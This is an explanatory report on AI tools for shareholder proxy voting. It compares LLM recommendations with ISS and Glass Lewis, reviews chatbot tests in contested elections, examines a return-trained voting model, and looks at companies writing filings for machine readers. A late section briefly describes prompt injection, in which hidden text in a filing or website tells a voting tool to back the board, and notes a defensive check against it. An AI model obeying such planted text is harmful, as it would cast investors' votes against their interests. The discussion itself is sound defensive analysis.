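The model agreed with ISS most often on established governance reforms. It matched ISS on 99.5 percent of 189 proposals to elect every director annually and on 89 percent of 335 proposals about shareholders' right to call special meetings. It matched ISS on only 61 percent of the 494 proposals about independent board chairs, the most common subject. Lee and Souther see no significant outliers among the major types of proposal, but differences of this size would matter to a manager choosing which votes to automate.

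Vague guidelines were the hardest to apply. On the 1,205 proposals that ISS's guidelines left to case-by-case judgement, the model matched ISS about 62 percent of the time. ISS supported 74 percent of these proposals, so always voting "For" would again have done better.

Lee and Souther also argue that ISS has become more subjective. They find that case-by-case guidelines rose from 15 percent of the guidelines ISS applied to shareholder proposals in 2010 to 45 percent in 2021. But 2010 is an unusually low starting point, and the share of proposals judged case by case rose only from 21 percent in 2009 to 27 percent in 2021.

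ISS may have caused some of the disagreements between its recommendations and the model's. In 2011 it supported only 59 percent of the proposals that its published guidelines endorsed without exception. Lee and Souther treat the remaining cases as ISS contradicting its own policy. If they are right, the rate of agreement with ISS understates how well the model followed the guidelines. But ISS may instead have left its conditions out of the published text from 2010 to 2012 while its analysts kept applying them. The number of guidelines endorsing proposals without exception jumped from 3 in 2009 to 25 in 2010, then fell from 27 in 2012 to 1 in 2013.

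### Whether the model remembered the answers

Meta released Llama 3.3 three years after the last of these votes, so its training data may include their outcomes. This problem is called look-ahead bias. Telling the model to ignore later information doesn't remove that information from it.

Lee and Souther's better safeguard was to delete all organization names from the three texts. If the model had been recalling ISS's recommendations for particular companies, agreement should have fallen, but it rose slightly, from 75.0 to 76.1 percent with the guideline and from 71.7 to 73.3 percent without it. They also point out that ISS keeps most of its recommendations behind a paywall, so the training text probably contained few of them.

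This makes it unlikely that memory of ISS's recommendations explains the results, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of hindsight. A distinctive detail, such as Abbott's 175,000 shares, could identify a company without its name, and a model trained in the 2020s has learned which reforms became standard practice after 2009. Lee and Souther report the version without names only for agreement with ISS, not for their tests of shareholder support and later incidents, where knowledge of the future would help most.

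### Shareholder support and later incidents

Agreement with ISS is a poor standard if ISS is biased, so Lee and Souther also compared the model's recommendations with shareholders' votes. Among proposals that ISS supported, those the model also supported won 40.2 percent of the vote on average, and those it opposed won 33.9 percent. Among proposals that ISS opposed, the figures were 12.9 and 9.2 percent.

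Most of this gap reflects the kinds of proposal the model favored. When Lee and Souther compared proposals of the same type and accounted for ISS's recommendation, the company and the year, a "For" from the model was associated with 1.3 more points of support, and a "For" from ISS with 19.6 more. This comparison favors ISS because investors read its recommendations before they voted but did not see the model's. The model's 1.3 points are statistically significant and suggest that it picked up something shareholders cared about, but the difference is probably too small for most boards to notice.

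The result was similar, at 1.4 points, among mutual funds that disagreed with ISS on more than 5 percent of their votes. Lee and Souther consider these funds better informed. The threshold is low, since a fund could agree with ISS 94 percent of the time and still meet it.

Among companies where environmental and social proposals failed, those where the model had supported the proposal had between 43 and 96 percent more serious environmental and social incidents in the following year, depending on the statistical controls. ISS's recommendations did not predict such incidents, and neither ISS nor the model predicted governance incidents.

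The incident result would be valuable if it held up, but it comes from only slightly more than 300 observations and is particularly vulnerable to look-ahead bias. News reports of accidents and scandals are widely available as training text, so the model may have learned which companies later had them. *Beyond Bias* also doesn't test whether following the model's advice would have made shareholders richer, a question that *The AI Proxy Advisor* (2026) examines with models trained for that purpose.

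### Companies that hire governance consultants

Lee and Souther built the model partly to measure bias in ISS's advice. Some companies disclose that they have hired a governance consultant, who may help them gain proxy advisors' support. If consultants succeed, ISS should oppose more shareholder proposals at these companies than its guidelines suggest.

The data fit that prediction. At companies with a disclosed consultant, ISS opposed a proposal that the model supported in 19.9 percent of 507 cases, compared with 12.3 percent of 4,059 cases at other companies. The gap was still between 7 and 9 percentage points after Lee and Souther controlled for other differences between companies and proposals.

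The model approved about the same share of proposals in both groups, 83 percent with a consultant and 81 percent without, so ISS's behavior accounts for the gap. However, the model had only the texts and might miss changes a company had already made. For example, a good consultant might persuade a company to publish its emissions or tighten its share ownership rules. ISS could then follow its guideline and oppose a proposal because the company had already done most of what was proposed.

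Glass Lewis also sells consulting, but the pattern is weaker for its recommendations. In Lee and Souther's statistical model that uses them, the effect is 0.8 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero, although they describe the effect as significant in all six of their models.

The 2025 blog post called the findings evidence that consultants "influence proxy adviser recommendations". But in the 2026 paper, Lee and Souther don't attribute the pattern to any single cause, because the disclosures rarely name the consultant, the consultant may have no connection to ISS, and a company that hires one has probably stepped up its lobbying in other ways too. In their summary for ECGI, they add that they aren't claiming consultants buy favorable recommendations, and that they see AI as a check on proxy advisors and not a replacement.

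### An early trial with GPT-4

A much smaller trial from 2023 shows what can go wrong when a model both writes and applies the guideline. For *Outsourcing Voting to AI*, a Fordham law journal article, Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to devise a corporate governance scoring system and then advise on the seven items on Bank of America's 2022 ballot.

GPT-4 assigned 20 percent of the score each to board composition and executive pay, 15 percent to environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors, and the rest to five other categories. It also gave companies credit for takeover defenses, which generally weaken shareholders' rights, until Wang corrected it.

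GPT-4 recommended voting for all seven items on the ballot, including three shareholder proposals that the board opposed: a civil rights audit, an end to financing new fossil fuel supplies, and a report on charitable donations. Wang infers that GPT-4 leans towards ESG causes. Since it supported every item, it could equally have a general tendency to approve proposals, as Llama did.

GPT-4 argued fluently for the pay plan, but Wang found that it got the chief executive's 2021 pay wrong, giving $32.0 million when the company's summary pay table showed about $23.7 million. GPT-4 may have used a different measure rather than miscalculated. Boards often announce what they awarded for a year's work, while the summary table counts share awards in the year the company grants them. Voters would still need to know which figure the argument used.

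Wang also trained an older model, GPT-3.5, on the proxy statement and GPT-4's guidelines. It recommended voting against the fossil fuel proposal. Its explanation was that this would "express opposition to the use of fossil fuels", when the vote would do the opposite. Lee and Souther's model gave no explanations, so their test couldn't have caught this kind of mistake.

### Chatbots in contested elections

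Contested elections are harder to reduce to a guideline because shareholders have to judge which side would run the company better. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, by Estin, Capuano and Fallati of the communications consultancy Kekst CNC, describes a test in which the firm asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity to recommend votes in past contests without giving them a voting policy. The test covered nearly 50 contests from 2023 to 2025, according to *Proxy Voting*, a post by Ervine (2026) on a corporate law blog.

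Shareholders in these contests could pick candidates from both sides, so a recommendation could also be split. The table combines Ervine's figures with those of Estin and colleagues. Its last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| | For the company | For the activist | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four chatbots, average | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| ISS | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| Glass Lewis | 55% | 42% | 3% |
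| Actual results | 59% | 14% | 27% |

Kekst's headline finding is that AI is more likely than proxy advisors to support activists. But the chatbots gave activists full support only 3 percentage points more often than Glass Lewis did, a difference of one or two contests out of 50. They backed companies much less often, and most of that gap with Glass Lewis comes from split recommendations, which can mean that a chatbot's analysis partly favored both sides.

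The chatbots also differed in how often they supported the company, from 23 percent of contests for Gemini to 41 percent for Perplexity. If 37 percent is a simple average of the four, ChatGPT and Claude must both have been close to 41 percent. Gemini would then account for much of the difference between chatbots, and an investor's choice of product could matter more than the general tendency.

Because Kekst ran the test after the votes, the chatbots may have had access to the results. They evidently didn't just repeat them, or they would have backed companies more often. But later events could still have affected their choices. If a board won and the company's share price then fell, a chatbot searching the web afterwards would find a stronger case for the activist than shareholders had seen before the vote.

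Kekst also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it advises companies on how to communicate during these contests. Kekst CNC's *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* (2026), the summary on its website, urges companies to treat AI "with the same rigor as any proxy advisor". Kekst's research partner, Five Blocks, manages clients' reputations in search engines and AI products. Both firms gain if clients believe they now need to influence chatbots' answers, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

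Ervine thinks the results best show what an individual investor would get from a chatbot. She quotes the founder of Pennant AI, who calls the rate of support for activists "the wrong scoreboard" because what matters is whether AI can follow a particular investor's policy. That objection is fair for a large manager, but Estin and colleagues expect many small and midsize institutions to use ordinary chatbots. A firm with no detailed policy on contested elections would get something close to the chatbot's default answer.

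### How much chatbots borrow from ISS and Glass Lewis

The chatbots' most common reason for backing either side was that ISS or Glass Lewis had done so. Well over half of all responses mentioned the advisors' recommendations, and Claude cited their support in nearly every answer that favored a company. *How is AI reshaping shareholder activism communications?* (Giblin, 2026), an interview, quotes Capuano as saying that in more than 70 percent of the recommendations in favor of a company, the company had claimed the backing of ISS or Glass Lewis.

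An investor who replaces a proxy advisor with a chatbot may therefore still be getting the advisor's opinion secondhand, without paying for the research or seeing the analysis behind it. If enough investors did this, they would undermine the business that produces the opinions the chatbots cite.

The reasons a chatbot gives are weak evidence of what produced its recommendation, because it can reach the recommendation on other grounds and then cite whatever supports it. This may explain why the chatbots often cited the advisors but backed companies far less than the advisors did. Kekst could test the advisors' influence by removing every mention of ISS and Glass Lewis from the material and counting how many recommendations change.

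Other common reasons for backing activists were a weak share price and poor governance, while those for backing companies were confidence in the existing strategy and the lack of a clear alternative from the activist. The chatbots rarely used some traditional arguments. Only 5 percent of recommendations to back a company included the argument that the activist was a short-term investor or didn't represent shareholders' true interests.

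Press releases made up nearly a third of the sources the chatbots cited, and leading news outlets only 6 percent. The chatbots almost never cited the long slide presentations that companies and activists prepare for ISS, Glass Lewis and large investors. Capuano told Giblin that the two sides owned or controlled half of the cited sources. Much of the chatbots' evidence therefore came from the two sides' own publicity, often through automated websites that reprint it, which gives companies and activists a reason to write for chatbots.

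### How often the answer changes

Kekst asked the chatbots the same questions at different times and from different places. In 38 percent of the contests, a chatbot changed its vote at least once. The reasons and sources it gave often changed too.

That figure is hard to interpret without the number of repeats, which Estin and colleagues don't report. If a chatbot gives its less common answer one time in ten, five repeats would produce at least one change in about 41 percent of contests, and ten repeats in about 65 percent. The 38 percent could therefore come from chatbots that are nearly always consistent or from ones that are close to guessing in some contests. An investor would need to know how often the less common answer appears, and in which contests.

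Lee and Souther made the model's answers repeatable by running Llama on their own computers with the random element off. Repeatability helps a manager who has to explain a vote to a client or regulator. The answers can still depend on the wording of the prompt. When Lee and Souther kept the guideline and texts the same but told the model to act as a fund manager instead of a proxy analyst, at least 226 of its 4,566 recommendations changed.

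### What models assume about ESG

When a guideline is missing or vague, a model's general assumptions may decide the vote. In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Li and Yu (2025) measured some of these assumptions by giving ten models two surveys that other researchers had designed for professional and individual investors. They told each model what kind of investor to imitate, asked every question 100 times and averaged the answers.

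The models rated environmental and social issues as more financially important than professional fund managers did, with an average of 2.84 compared with 2.29 on a scale from 0 to 4. The gap was widest on environmental subjects such as greenhouse gas emissions, where the ratings were 3.41 and 2.50. A third of the fund managers said they would not give up any return for better environmental or social performance, while none of the models gave that answer.

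Individual investors expected ESG funds to earn 5.2 percent a year over ten years, about 2 points less than the stock market. The models predicted 6.6 percent, only 0.2 points less than the market. Their answers also varied far less than the investors' did, partly because Li and Yu kept the randomness low and gave every model the same description of the investor to imitate.

To test whether the views that language models express in surveys carry over into financial work, Li and Yu examined more than 36,000 reports by stock analysts from 2023 and 2024, using software that detects AI-written text. After analysts began to use language models, they became more optimistic about companies with high ESG scores and slightly less optimistic about those with low scores. This is consistent with the models influencing the analysts, but the analysts chose when to adopt AI and may have been changing their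 views or coverage anyway. The detection software can also make mistakes.

A similar effect in voting would matter most to managers whose clients want votes decided on financial grounds alone. If the guideline is to support a climate report when the risk is "material", a model that rates climate risk higher than the manager does will support more of these reports than the manager would. Each vote would still appear to follow the manager's written policy, which wouldn't have changed.

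### What a guideline fixes and what it leaves to the model

In Lee and Souther's tests, ISS's voting guidelines brought two language models' rates of support for shareholder proposals much closer together. Given the same arguments and instructions but no guidelines, Llama supported 87 percent of the proposals and Qwen3 supported 8 percent. With the guidelines, which replaced most of each model's default policy, Llama supported 82 percent and Qwen3 supported 66 percent.

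The models Li and Yu surveyed gave such similar answers that a manager could not have predicted the gap between 87 and 8 percent from the survey. A manager therefore can't infer how a model will vote from its answers to opinion questions, and needs to test it on ballot items.

A numerical guideline requires the least judgment from the model, provided the model also receives the data needed to apply it. "Ten times base salary" is a clear rule, but for Abbott the model had neither the salary nor the share price. The prompt allowed only "For" or "Against", so the model could not report that this information was missing. Allowing a third answer, such as "cannot determine", would show how often this happens.

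The model's interpretation of terms such as "rigorous" or "comparable to industry peers" depends much more on its training, even when the data are complete. A manager could reduce the effect of training by adding examples to the guideline of past cases that the firm did and did not consider rigorous. Lee and Souther gave their model no examples because they wanted to test its basic ability to follow instructions, so a manager's system might do better than theirs.

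It isn't clear how much better any system could do. ISS's analysts apply case-by-case guidelines with information that the model never saw, and two of them might disagree about the same proposal. Lee and Souther don't measure how often people given the same few pages would reach the same answer. The model's 62 percent would be close to human performance if two experienced analysts agreed on 65 percent of case-by-case proposals, but poor if they agreed on 95 percent. A manager could make this comparison before the next season by having two members of its stewardship team vote separately on a few hundred past proposals and running the model on the same set.

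## A model trained to vote for higher company value

Bakker, Couvert, Demir and Michaely trained the model in *The AI Proxy Advisor* on past votes to predict how a company's share price would react if a ballot item passed and if it failed. The model recommends whichever result has the higher predicted return. Unlike the system that Lee and Souther tested, it has no voting guideline.

The model bases its recommendation on the item's sponsor (management or a shareholder), the item's topic, and eleven measures of the company, such as size, debt, profitability, dividends and governance ratings. It is not a language model and does not read proxy statements, so it would give the same recommendation for a generous share plan and a modest one at the same company. Bakker and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, only to sort items into seven topics.

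### How the model reaches a recommendation

The model predicts an abnormal return, the part of a share's return that wider market movements don't explain. Bakker and colleagues measure it over three days, centered on the day of the vote. They estimate what the share should have earned, given how the whole market, small companies, cheap companies and companies whose shares had recently done well performed on those days, and subtract that from its actual return. If the estimate is 0.9 percent and the share rose 1.2 percent, the abnormal return is 0.3 percent.

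Three kinds of program, called base learners, make the predictions. A random forest averages many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is debt above 40 percent of assets?". XGBoost also uses trees but builds them in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums. The researchers trained each kind separately on items that passed and items that failed, producing six models. Another XGBoost model, trained on the base learners' predictions for 2015 to 2019, combines their outputs into one prediction for each outcome.

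The researchers first trained the base learners on votes from 2007 to 2014, then retrained them every year on the data available by that point. They kept 2020 to 2024 for the final test. Each prediction uses only earlier votes, so the test largely avoids the look-ahead bias that weakens tests of language models.

Suppose a company asks shareholders to approve a share plan for its staff. The numbers below are invented.

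| Predicted abnormal return | If the plan passes | If the plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −0.3% | +0.2% |
| XGBoost | +0.1% | +0.5% |
| Neural network | −0.4% | −0.1% |
| Combined | −0.2% | +0.3% |

The combined prediction is higher if the plan fails, so the model recommends "Against". It would make the same recommendation if the two predictions were only 0.01 points apart, because it cannot abstain. Suppose the plan passes with 56 percent of the vote and the abnormal return is −0.7 percent. The researchers count this as an outcome that didn't match the model's recommendation and include the −0.7 percent in the average for that group. Nobody can observe what the return would have been if the plan had failed, so the researchers can only judge the model by comparing group averages.

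### Why only close votes count

Share prices react to surprises. If a plan would add 2 percent to a company's value and traders think it 95 percent likely to pass, the price already includes 1.9 points of the gain, and passage adds only 0.1. If they think the odds are even, passage adds 1 point and defeat takes 1 away.

Close votes also help show whether a vote's result affects returns, by the same reasoning as Malenko and Shen's test of ISS's pay rule. A company whose proposal wins 50.1 percent of the vote should be much like one whose proposal wins 49.9 percent, so a difference in their returns can be attributed to the result. Cuñat and Gine, in *The Vote Is Cast*, applied this method, called regression discontinuity, to shareholder votes and found that passing a governance proposal brought an abnormal return of 1.3 percent on the day of the vote.

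Bakker and colleagues kept only items whose support fell within 20 points of the majority threshold. That left 4,270 of more than 200,000 items, or about 2 percent, and 2,053 of those are from the test years. The model therefore learned from a few thousand unusual votes, and its results don't cover the uncontested items that make up most of a manager's workload.

### Returns when the outcome matched the model

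The table gives the main results in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The third column shows how much higher the abnormal return was when the outcome matched the model than when it didn't. The last two columns compare this difference with the same difference for each proxy advisor.

| Distance from the threshold | Votes | Gap for the model | Lead over ISS | Lead over Glass Lewis |
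|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 181 | 1.51 (0.62) | 1.99 (0.76) | 1.53 (0.76) |
| 3.8 points | 296 | 1.17 (0.44) | 1.29 (0.52) | 1.18 (0.59) |
| 5 points | 388 | 0.97 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.49) | 0.94 (0.50) |
| 7.5 points | 615 | 0.93 (0.35) | 0.94 (0.49) | 0.76 (0.50) |
| 10 points | 816 | 0.76 (0.32) | 0.83 (0.43) | 0.44 (0.47) |
| 20 points, with statistical controls | 2,053 | 0.47 (0.31) | 0.31 (0.37) | 0.50 (0.38) |

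The six gaps average 0.97 percentage points, which the headline figure rounds to about 1. Each wider band contains the votes in the narrower ones, so the six gaps aren't independent evidence. Most of the gap comes from losses when the vote went against the model. In the 5-point band, the average return was 0.03 percent when the outcome matched the model's position and −0.94 percent when it didn't.

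Bakker and colleagues use one-sided tests, which check only whether the gap is above zero and are easier to pass than the usual two-sided tests. In a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the model's own gap would be significant in every band except the widest, and its lead over the advisors would be significant only in the two narrowest. The paper describes the lead over Glass Lewis as significant in every band, but in the 10-point band that lead is smaller than its standard error.

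These figures are also averages over very noisy data. The standard errors imply that three-day returns typically vary by around 4 points from one vote to the next, which is several times the gap. The model could therefore be right on average and still be a poor guide to any single vote.

One objection is that a share price reacts to everything at a meeting, not just one item. To test this, the researchers dropped meetings where some close votes matched the model and others didn't, and the average gap rose to 1.2 points.

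An investor also doesn't know beforehand which votes will be close. Bakker and colleagues trained a second model to predict vote results and repeated the test on items it predicted would be close. The gap was positive in every band, but across all 999 items it was only 0.40 points, with a standard error of 0.43. That figure is probably closest to what a manager using the tool could have expected, and it is indistinguishable from zero.

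### Gains over the following year

A three-day price move can reverse, so the researchers also measured performance over 180 trading days. They took votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold and kept those where the model predicted a larger than usual difference between passing and failing. Companies where the outcome matched the model's vote did 13 percentage points better than the others. That is a very large difference for one vote, and the paper gives no standard error for it. If the selection kept about half of the 181 votes in that band, a few takeovers or collapses could account for much of the difference.

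The evidence from company accounts is more modest and easier to believe. Among about 386 votes within 7.5 points of the threshold, companies where the outcome matched the model had faster growth in the following year:

| Growth in the year after the vote | Difference (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Profit margin | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Sales | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Sales per employee | 6.1 | 2.9 |

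The year of the vote showed no detectable difference, which is reassuring because a vote could hardly change sales that quickly. Investment, return on equity and Tobin's Q showed no significant difference in either year. Tobin's Q compares a company's market value with its assets, and should rise if the vote lastingly increased the company's value.

The comparison also adjusts for each company's average, which removes permanent differences between companies. As a result, only companies with at least two close votes contribute to the estimate, so the effective sample is smaller than 386.

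### How much of the gap a blunt rule might explain

The model's votes imply that shareholders back management far too often. In the test years, 87 percent of the closely contested management items passed, and the model supported 29 percent of them. Shareholders passed an item that the model opposed in 67 percent of close director elections, 66 percent of close votes on share plans and 52 percent of close votes on pay. These directors and plans had already drawn heavy opposition, so the figures don't mean that the model would reject two-thirds of all directors.

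The model also rarely supported shareholders' own proposals, backing 12 percent of them. Bakker and colleagues say that it often favors separating the roles of chairman and chief executive, but their breakdown shows that it supported separation in only 17 percent of the close votes on that subject. Overall, the model recommended "Against" 78 percent of the time.

That means a much simpler rule, such as opposing every contested item, might have done nearly as well, but the researchers don't report how such a rule performs. That omission matters because, by their figures, about four in five of the outcomes that didn't match the model were votes on management items, while nearly two-thirds of those that did match were votes on shareholder proposals. The comparison in the five narrower bands, which have no statistical controls, is therefore partly between two kinds of proposal. The only version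 with controls has the smallest gap, but it also uses the widest band, so the controls may not be the reason.

Other research suggests that opposing management in close votes might by itself raise returns. Babenko, Choi and Sen (2022), in *Management (of) Proposals*, found that the narrow defeat of a management item brought an abnormal return of 5.3 percent, while passage brought a small loss. Their earlier summary (2018) put the gain at about 1.5 percent. Estimates from close votes evidently vary a good deal with the sample and method, which is a reason to be careful with a gap of 1 point.

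The model's recommendations depend more on the company's finances than on the proposal's topic, while ISS's follow the topic closely. A simple statistical formula explains 53 percent of the variation in ISS's recommendations and 16 percent of the variation in the model's. Bakker and colleagues attribute the lower figure to complex interactions that the formula would miss. But a lot of random noise in the model's recommendations would also produce a low figure.

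### What the match rates measure

The model's recommendation matched the result in 53.4 percent of the 2,053 close votes, compared with 28.1 percent for ISS and 50.3 percent for Glass Lewis. These figures only compare recommendations with whether an item passed. The researchers describe a match as shareholders "following" the recommendation, but shareholders could not have followed a model that didn't yet exist.

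The 53.4 percent match rate is almost exactly what chance would produce. If 87 percent of management items pass and the model supports 29 percent of them at random, its vote will match the outcome 34.5 percent of the time, and the actual figure was 34.7 percent. For shareholder proposals, chance gives 75.8 percent and the actual figure was 77.8 percent. The match rate is therefore no evidence that shareholders recognized the votes the model rates as valuable. It doesn't undermine the finding on returns, which depends on what happened after matches and mismatches, not on how many there were.

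ISS's 28 percent match rate has more to do with how items entered the sample. Management items usually pass easily, and many become close only because ISS opposes them. If ISS's opposition cuts support for a pay plan from 90 percent to 65 percent, the plan still passes and the result counts as a mismatch, even though ISS moved a quarter of the vote. In this sample ISS opposed 80 percent of management items, far more than in the market as a whole. The match rates therefore can't support Bakker and colleagues' conclusion that shareholders may identify valuable votes better than the advisors do.

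### How fair the test is to ISS and Glass Lewis

ISS no longer sells its recommendations to academics, and Glass Lewis never did, so Bakker and colleagues used estimates from Zytnick's *Imputing Proxy Advisor Recommendations* (2025), which infers the recommendations from funds' published votes. If several funds that nearly always follow ISS all opposed a director, ISS very probably did too. In a check against real recommendations, the method produced estimates for 96.4 percent of ISS's recommendations, and 99.6 percent of those estimates were correct. For Glass Lewis, the figures were 90.8 percent and 99.0 percent. Recommendations on contested items are harder to estimate, but errors this rare probably don't explain the results.

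A bigger limitation is that the estimates cover only the advisors' house policies, while many clients receive advice based on their own policies. The test also judges ISS by share-price effects, which ISS generally doesn't try to estimate. The results still matter to clients who assumed that its advice would raise returns. In the 10-point band, returns were 0.28 points lower when the outcome matched ISS's recommendation than when it didn't, and 0.25 points higher when it matched Glass Lewis's. With standard errors of about 0.35, neither difference is distinguishable from zero, though either advisor's recommendations could have a modest benefit or harm that the test didn't detect.

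Matsusaka and Shu (2022) instead tested whether proxy advice led other funds to vote the way informed funds did, counting a fund as informed if it had downloaded documents about the company from the SEC's website before voting. From 2004 to 2017, Glass Lewis's advice generally did, while ISS's more often led funds to vote the opposite way. Neither study found that ISS's advice served investors well, but a manager's opinion of Glass Lewis could depend on which study's measure the manager prefers.

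Bakker and colleagues also added the advisors' recommendations to their model's inputs. Adding ISS's recommendations made no clear difference. Adding Glass Lewis's made the model do significantly worse in every band but the widest, and the researchers suggest that these recommendations added noise. If so, one more input was enough to remove the model's advantage, which makes its success with the original inputs look fragile.

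### When management can see the count

Luck often doesn't decide which side of the threshold a close vote lands on, although the case for using close votes depends on it. Companies can usually see a running count before the meeting, which their opponents rarely can, and they have time to act on it.

In May 2009 the consumer goods company Jarden asked shareholders to approve a share plan at its annual meeting. Shareholders approved the other items and gave the company permission to adjourn. The company postponed the vote on the plan by a week, and the plan then passed by less than 0.3 percent. Babenko and colleagues, who describe this case, estimate that when a company's own item is heading for a narrow defeat, the company reverses the result about 65 percent of the time. Among 26,981 management items from 2003 to 2015, narrow passes outnumbered narrow failures by about 3.5 to 1.

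For shareholder proposals, by contrast, *Are Shareholder Votes Rigged?* (Bach and Metzger, 2016) found about 75 percent more narrow defeats than narrow wins. The published version, *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?* (Bach and Metzger, 2019), concluded that researchers cannot routinely use regression discontinuity on these votes.

Bakker and colleagues tested for this by looking for a jump in the number of votes at the threshold. They found none, but they pooled management items with shareholder proposals, so opposite distortions in the two groups could have cancelled out. For example, if 60 management items split 36 to 24 in favor of passing and 40 shareholder proposals split 14 to 26, the total is 50 on each side. Testing the two groups separately would show whether this happened.

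The problem could be worst for management items that ISS opposed, which made up most of the management items in Bakker and colleagues' sample. *Density Discontinuity Regression* (Tokdar, Sen and colleagues, 2025) estimated that management items were on average 5.6 times as common just above the threshold as just below it when ISS opposed them, and 2.2 times as common when ISS supported them. If managers who rescue failing proposals also tend to run their companies badly, companies where proposals narrowly passed would have done worse even if the proposals had failed.

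Babenko and colleagues argue that price reactions are still informative, because news that an item has passed can only make passage more certain. If the share price falls on that news, it suggests that traders disliked the item. This supports the direction of the model's result more than its size.

### Whose objective the model serves

Bakker and colleagues call the model a benchmark for value-maximizing votes and don't tell shareholders to follow it. Investors with other goals, such as environmental ones, can use it to see what those goals cost. But they also suggest that institutional investors build such tools into their voting, and they describe departures from the recommendations as mistakes, though a departure from a benchmark might equally be deliberate.

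They report that environmental and social goals don't explain the departures, because votes on those topics matched the model about as often as other votes did. This is weak evidence about motives, because an investor can oppose a director over climate policy and the vote would count as a board matter.

A three-day return partly reflects a company's long-term prospects, because its share price depends on what traders expect it to earn for years. But the return measures only their first reaction, which may be wrong, and only for one company. A pension fund that owns shares in most of the market might accept a small loss at a polluting company to protect its other holdings, and this model can't account for that.

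The researchers considered training the model to predict the result shareholders would choose, but rejected this objective because uninformed shareholders often vote for harmful proposals. Their second model nevertheless has that objective. It uses the same kinds of input and correctly predicted 81 percent of the close votes. A tool that followed the second model's predictions would side with management on most close management items, while the model trained on returns opposes management on 71 percent of those items. Two of the researchers, Bakker and Demir, also worked on *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025), which proposes AI that votes according to each investor's preferences.

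Whoever trains a voting model has to choose among such objectives, and so decides what the owners of the shares are assumed to want. A manager that licensed the return-maximizing version would adopt a policy of opposing most contested pay plans and directors without having written one. The SEC requires managers to describe their voting policies to clients, and this manager's most informative disclosure would be the objective that the designers trained the model to maximize.

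## Companies that write for machine readers and investors that share a model

Tests on past votes use filings from years when companies had little reason to write for a language model and hardly any investor voted with one. These tests can't show what happens once AI voting is common. Companies may then write for the software, and investors whose tools use similar models may make the same mistake on the same ballot item.

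### How filings changed once programs read them

Companies have already adapted to earlier machine readers. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found that machine downloads of annual and quarterly reports from the SEC's website rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016. They counted a download as a machine's if it came from an internet address that fetched filings in batches.

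They then scored each filing on five features that make it easier for a program to process. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with a score 0.24 standard deviations higher. Other downloads had no meaningful relationship with the score, which suggests that companies were responding to machines rather than to general interest in their filings.

Companies also changed their wording. For years, researchers had judged tone by counting positive and negative words from a general-purpose Harvard dictionary. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published word lists made for finance, which became a leading tool for software that reads filings. Companies that expected many machine readers began to avoid words on the new negative list only after 2011, and they made no such change for words on the Harvard list. That timing is hard to explain unless managers were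 writing for the software. In the published version, Cao and colleagues add similar evidence from the 2018 release of BERT, an early language model.

The study covers financial reports and the investors who trade on them, so it is only indirect evidence about proxy statements and votes. Language models also don't work from a published list of bad words, but a company can learn how they respond by testing drafts on them. It could give ten drafts of its pay discussion to several commercial models, together with a large investor's public voting guideline, and file the one that gets the most support. ISS issues one recommendation per ballot item, which gives a company far fewer chances to learn what works.

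### What advisers tell companies to do

Companies now get plenty of advice on writing for AI, and most of it is harmless. The law-firm article on Mondaq advises boards to make their main reasons "easy to find and hard to misread", use consistent terms and explain anything unusual plainly. DFIN (2026), which sells filing software, recommends tagging data accurately and making sure figures in the text match those in the tables. IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* (2026) reports an academic finding that annual reports published as web pages influence language models more than PDFs do.

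Labrador's *Making Board Disclosures AI Legible* (2026) gives the most concrete examples of writing for machine readers. Many proxy statements show directors' skills as a grid of icons, which people understand at once but software may not be able to read. Labrador rebuilds the grid as a real table, so that software can match each mark to a director and a skill. Labrador also cites a July 2026 survey by the Center for Audit Quality in which only 2 percent of institutional investors said they don't use AI to review company filings. Labrador's business is designing these documents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and the survey result doesn't show that investors let AI decide how they vote.

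Changes like these help human readers too, including those who use screen readers. Other advice is aimed more at winning votes. Paul, Weiss' *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons* (2026) suggests that companies and activists may need to argue over an investor's data sources, weightings and assumptions instead of the vote itself. An investor persuaded to measure returns over five years instead of three might change its vote at hundreds of companies. Estin and colleagues recommend tailoring content to each chatbot. Press releases were the chatbots' largest source in their test, so they also ask whether the two sides in a contest should issue more of them to "flood the zone".

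It is unsettled whether any of this misleads AI readers. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) examined language models both as judges of companies' climate disclosures and as tools for improving them. Without constraints, a model was very good at greenwashing, especially when the original answer had a low rating. A company with a weak climate plan could therefore use one model to get a better rating from another. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, is more reassuring. AI-written language was more positive, but it did not appear to help managers mislead investors, and managers with the strongest motives to mislead tended to use less of it. However, people listened to those calls, and a model that reads thousands of proxy statements to decide votes may react differently.

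Companies might also disclose less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* presents a theoretical model based on the fact that AI sometimes invents information. If a company stays silent on a subject, investors may not know whether its silence is real or an AI error, so silence becomes safer for the company. Investors who worry about such errors also give less credit for only slightly favorable disclosures, so the company gains less by making them. A voting tool might therefore have less to read on the items where the company's case is weak.

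### Hidden instructions

A language model receives its user's instructions and the document it is reading as one stream of text, and it can confuse the two. Security researchers have shown that models sometimes follow instructions planted in a document, including in text that a human reader would not notice. In principle, someone could use such text to instruct a voting tool to support the board.

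A company that planted hidden text for AI systems in its own proxy statement would leave evidence in a permanent public filing and risk a fraud claim. Such text is more likely on websites that nobody checks, so a chatbot that searches the web is more exposed than a tool that reads only official filings. An investment manager can compare the text its software receives with what a person sees on the page, and send an analyst any filing where the two differ.

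### Whether people are harder to influence

Human analysts can also be persuaded. Companies hire governance consultants, call stewardship teams and send executives to meet proxy advisors. Calls and meetings have no effect on a model that is given only the filing. Efforts to persuade analysts may explain why Lee and Souther found more disagreement between their model and ISS at companies that disclosed a consultant.

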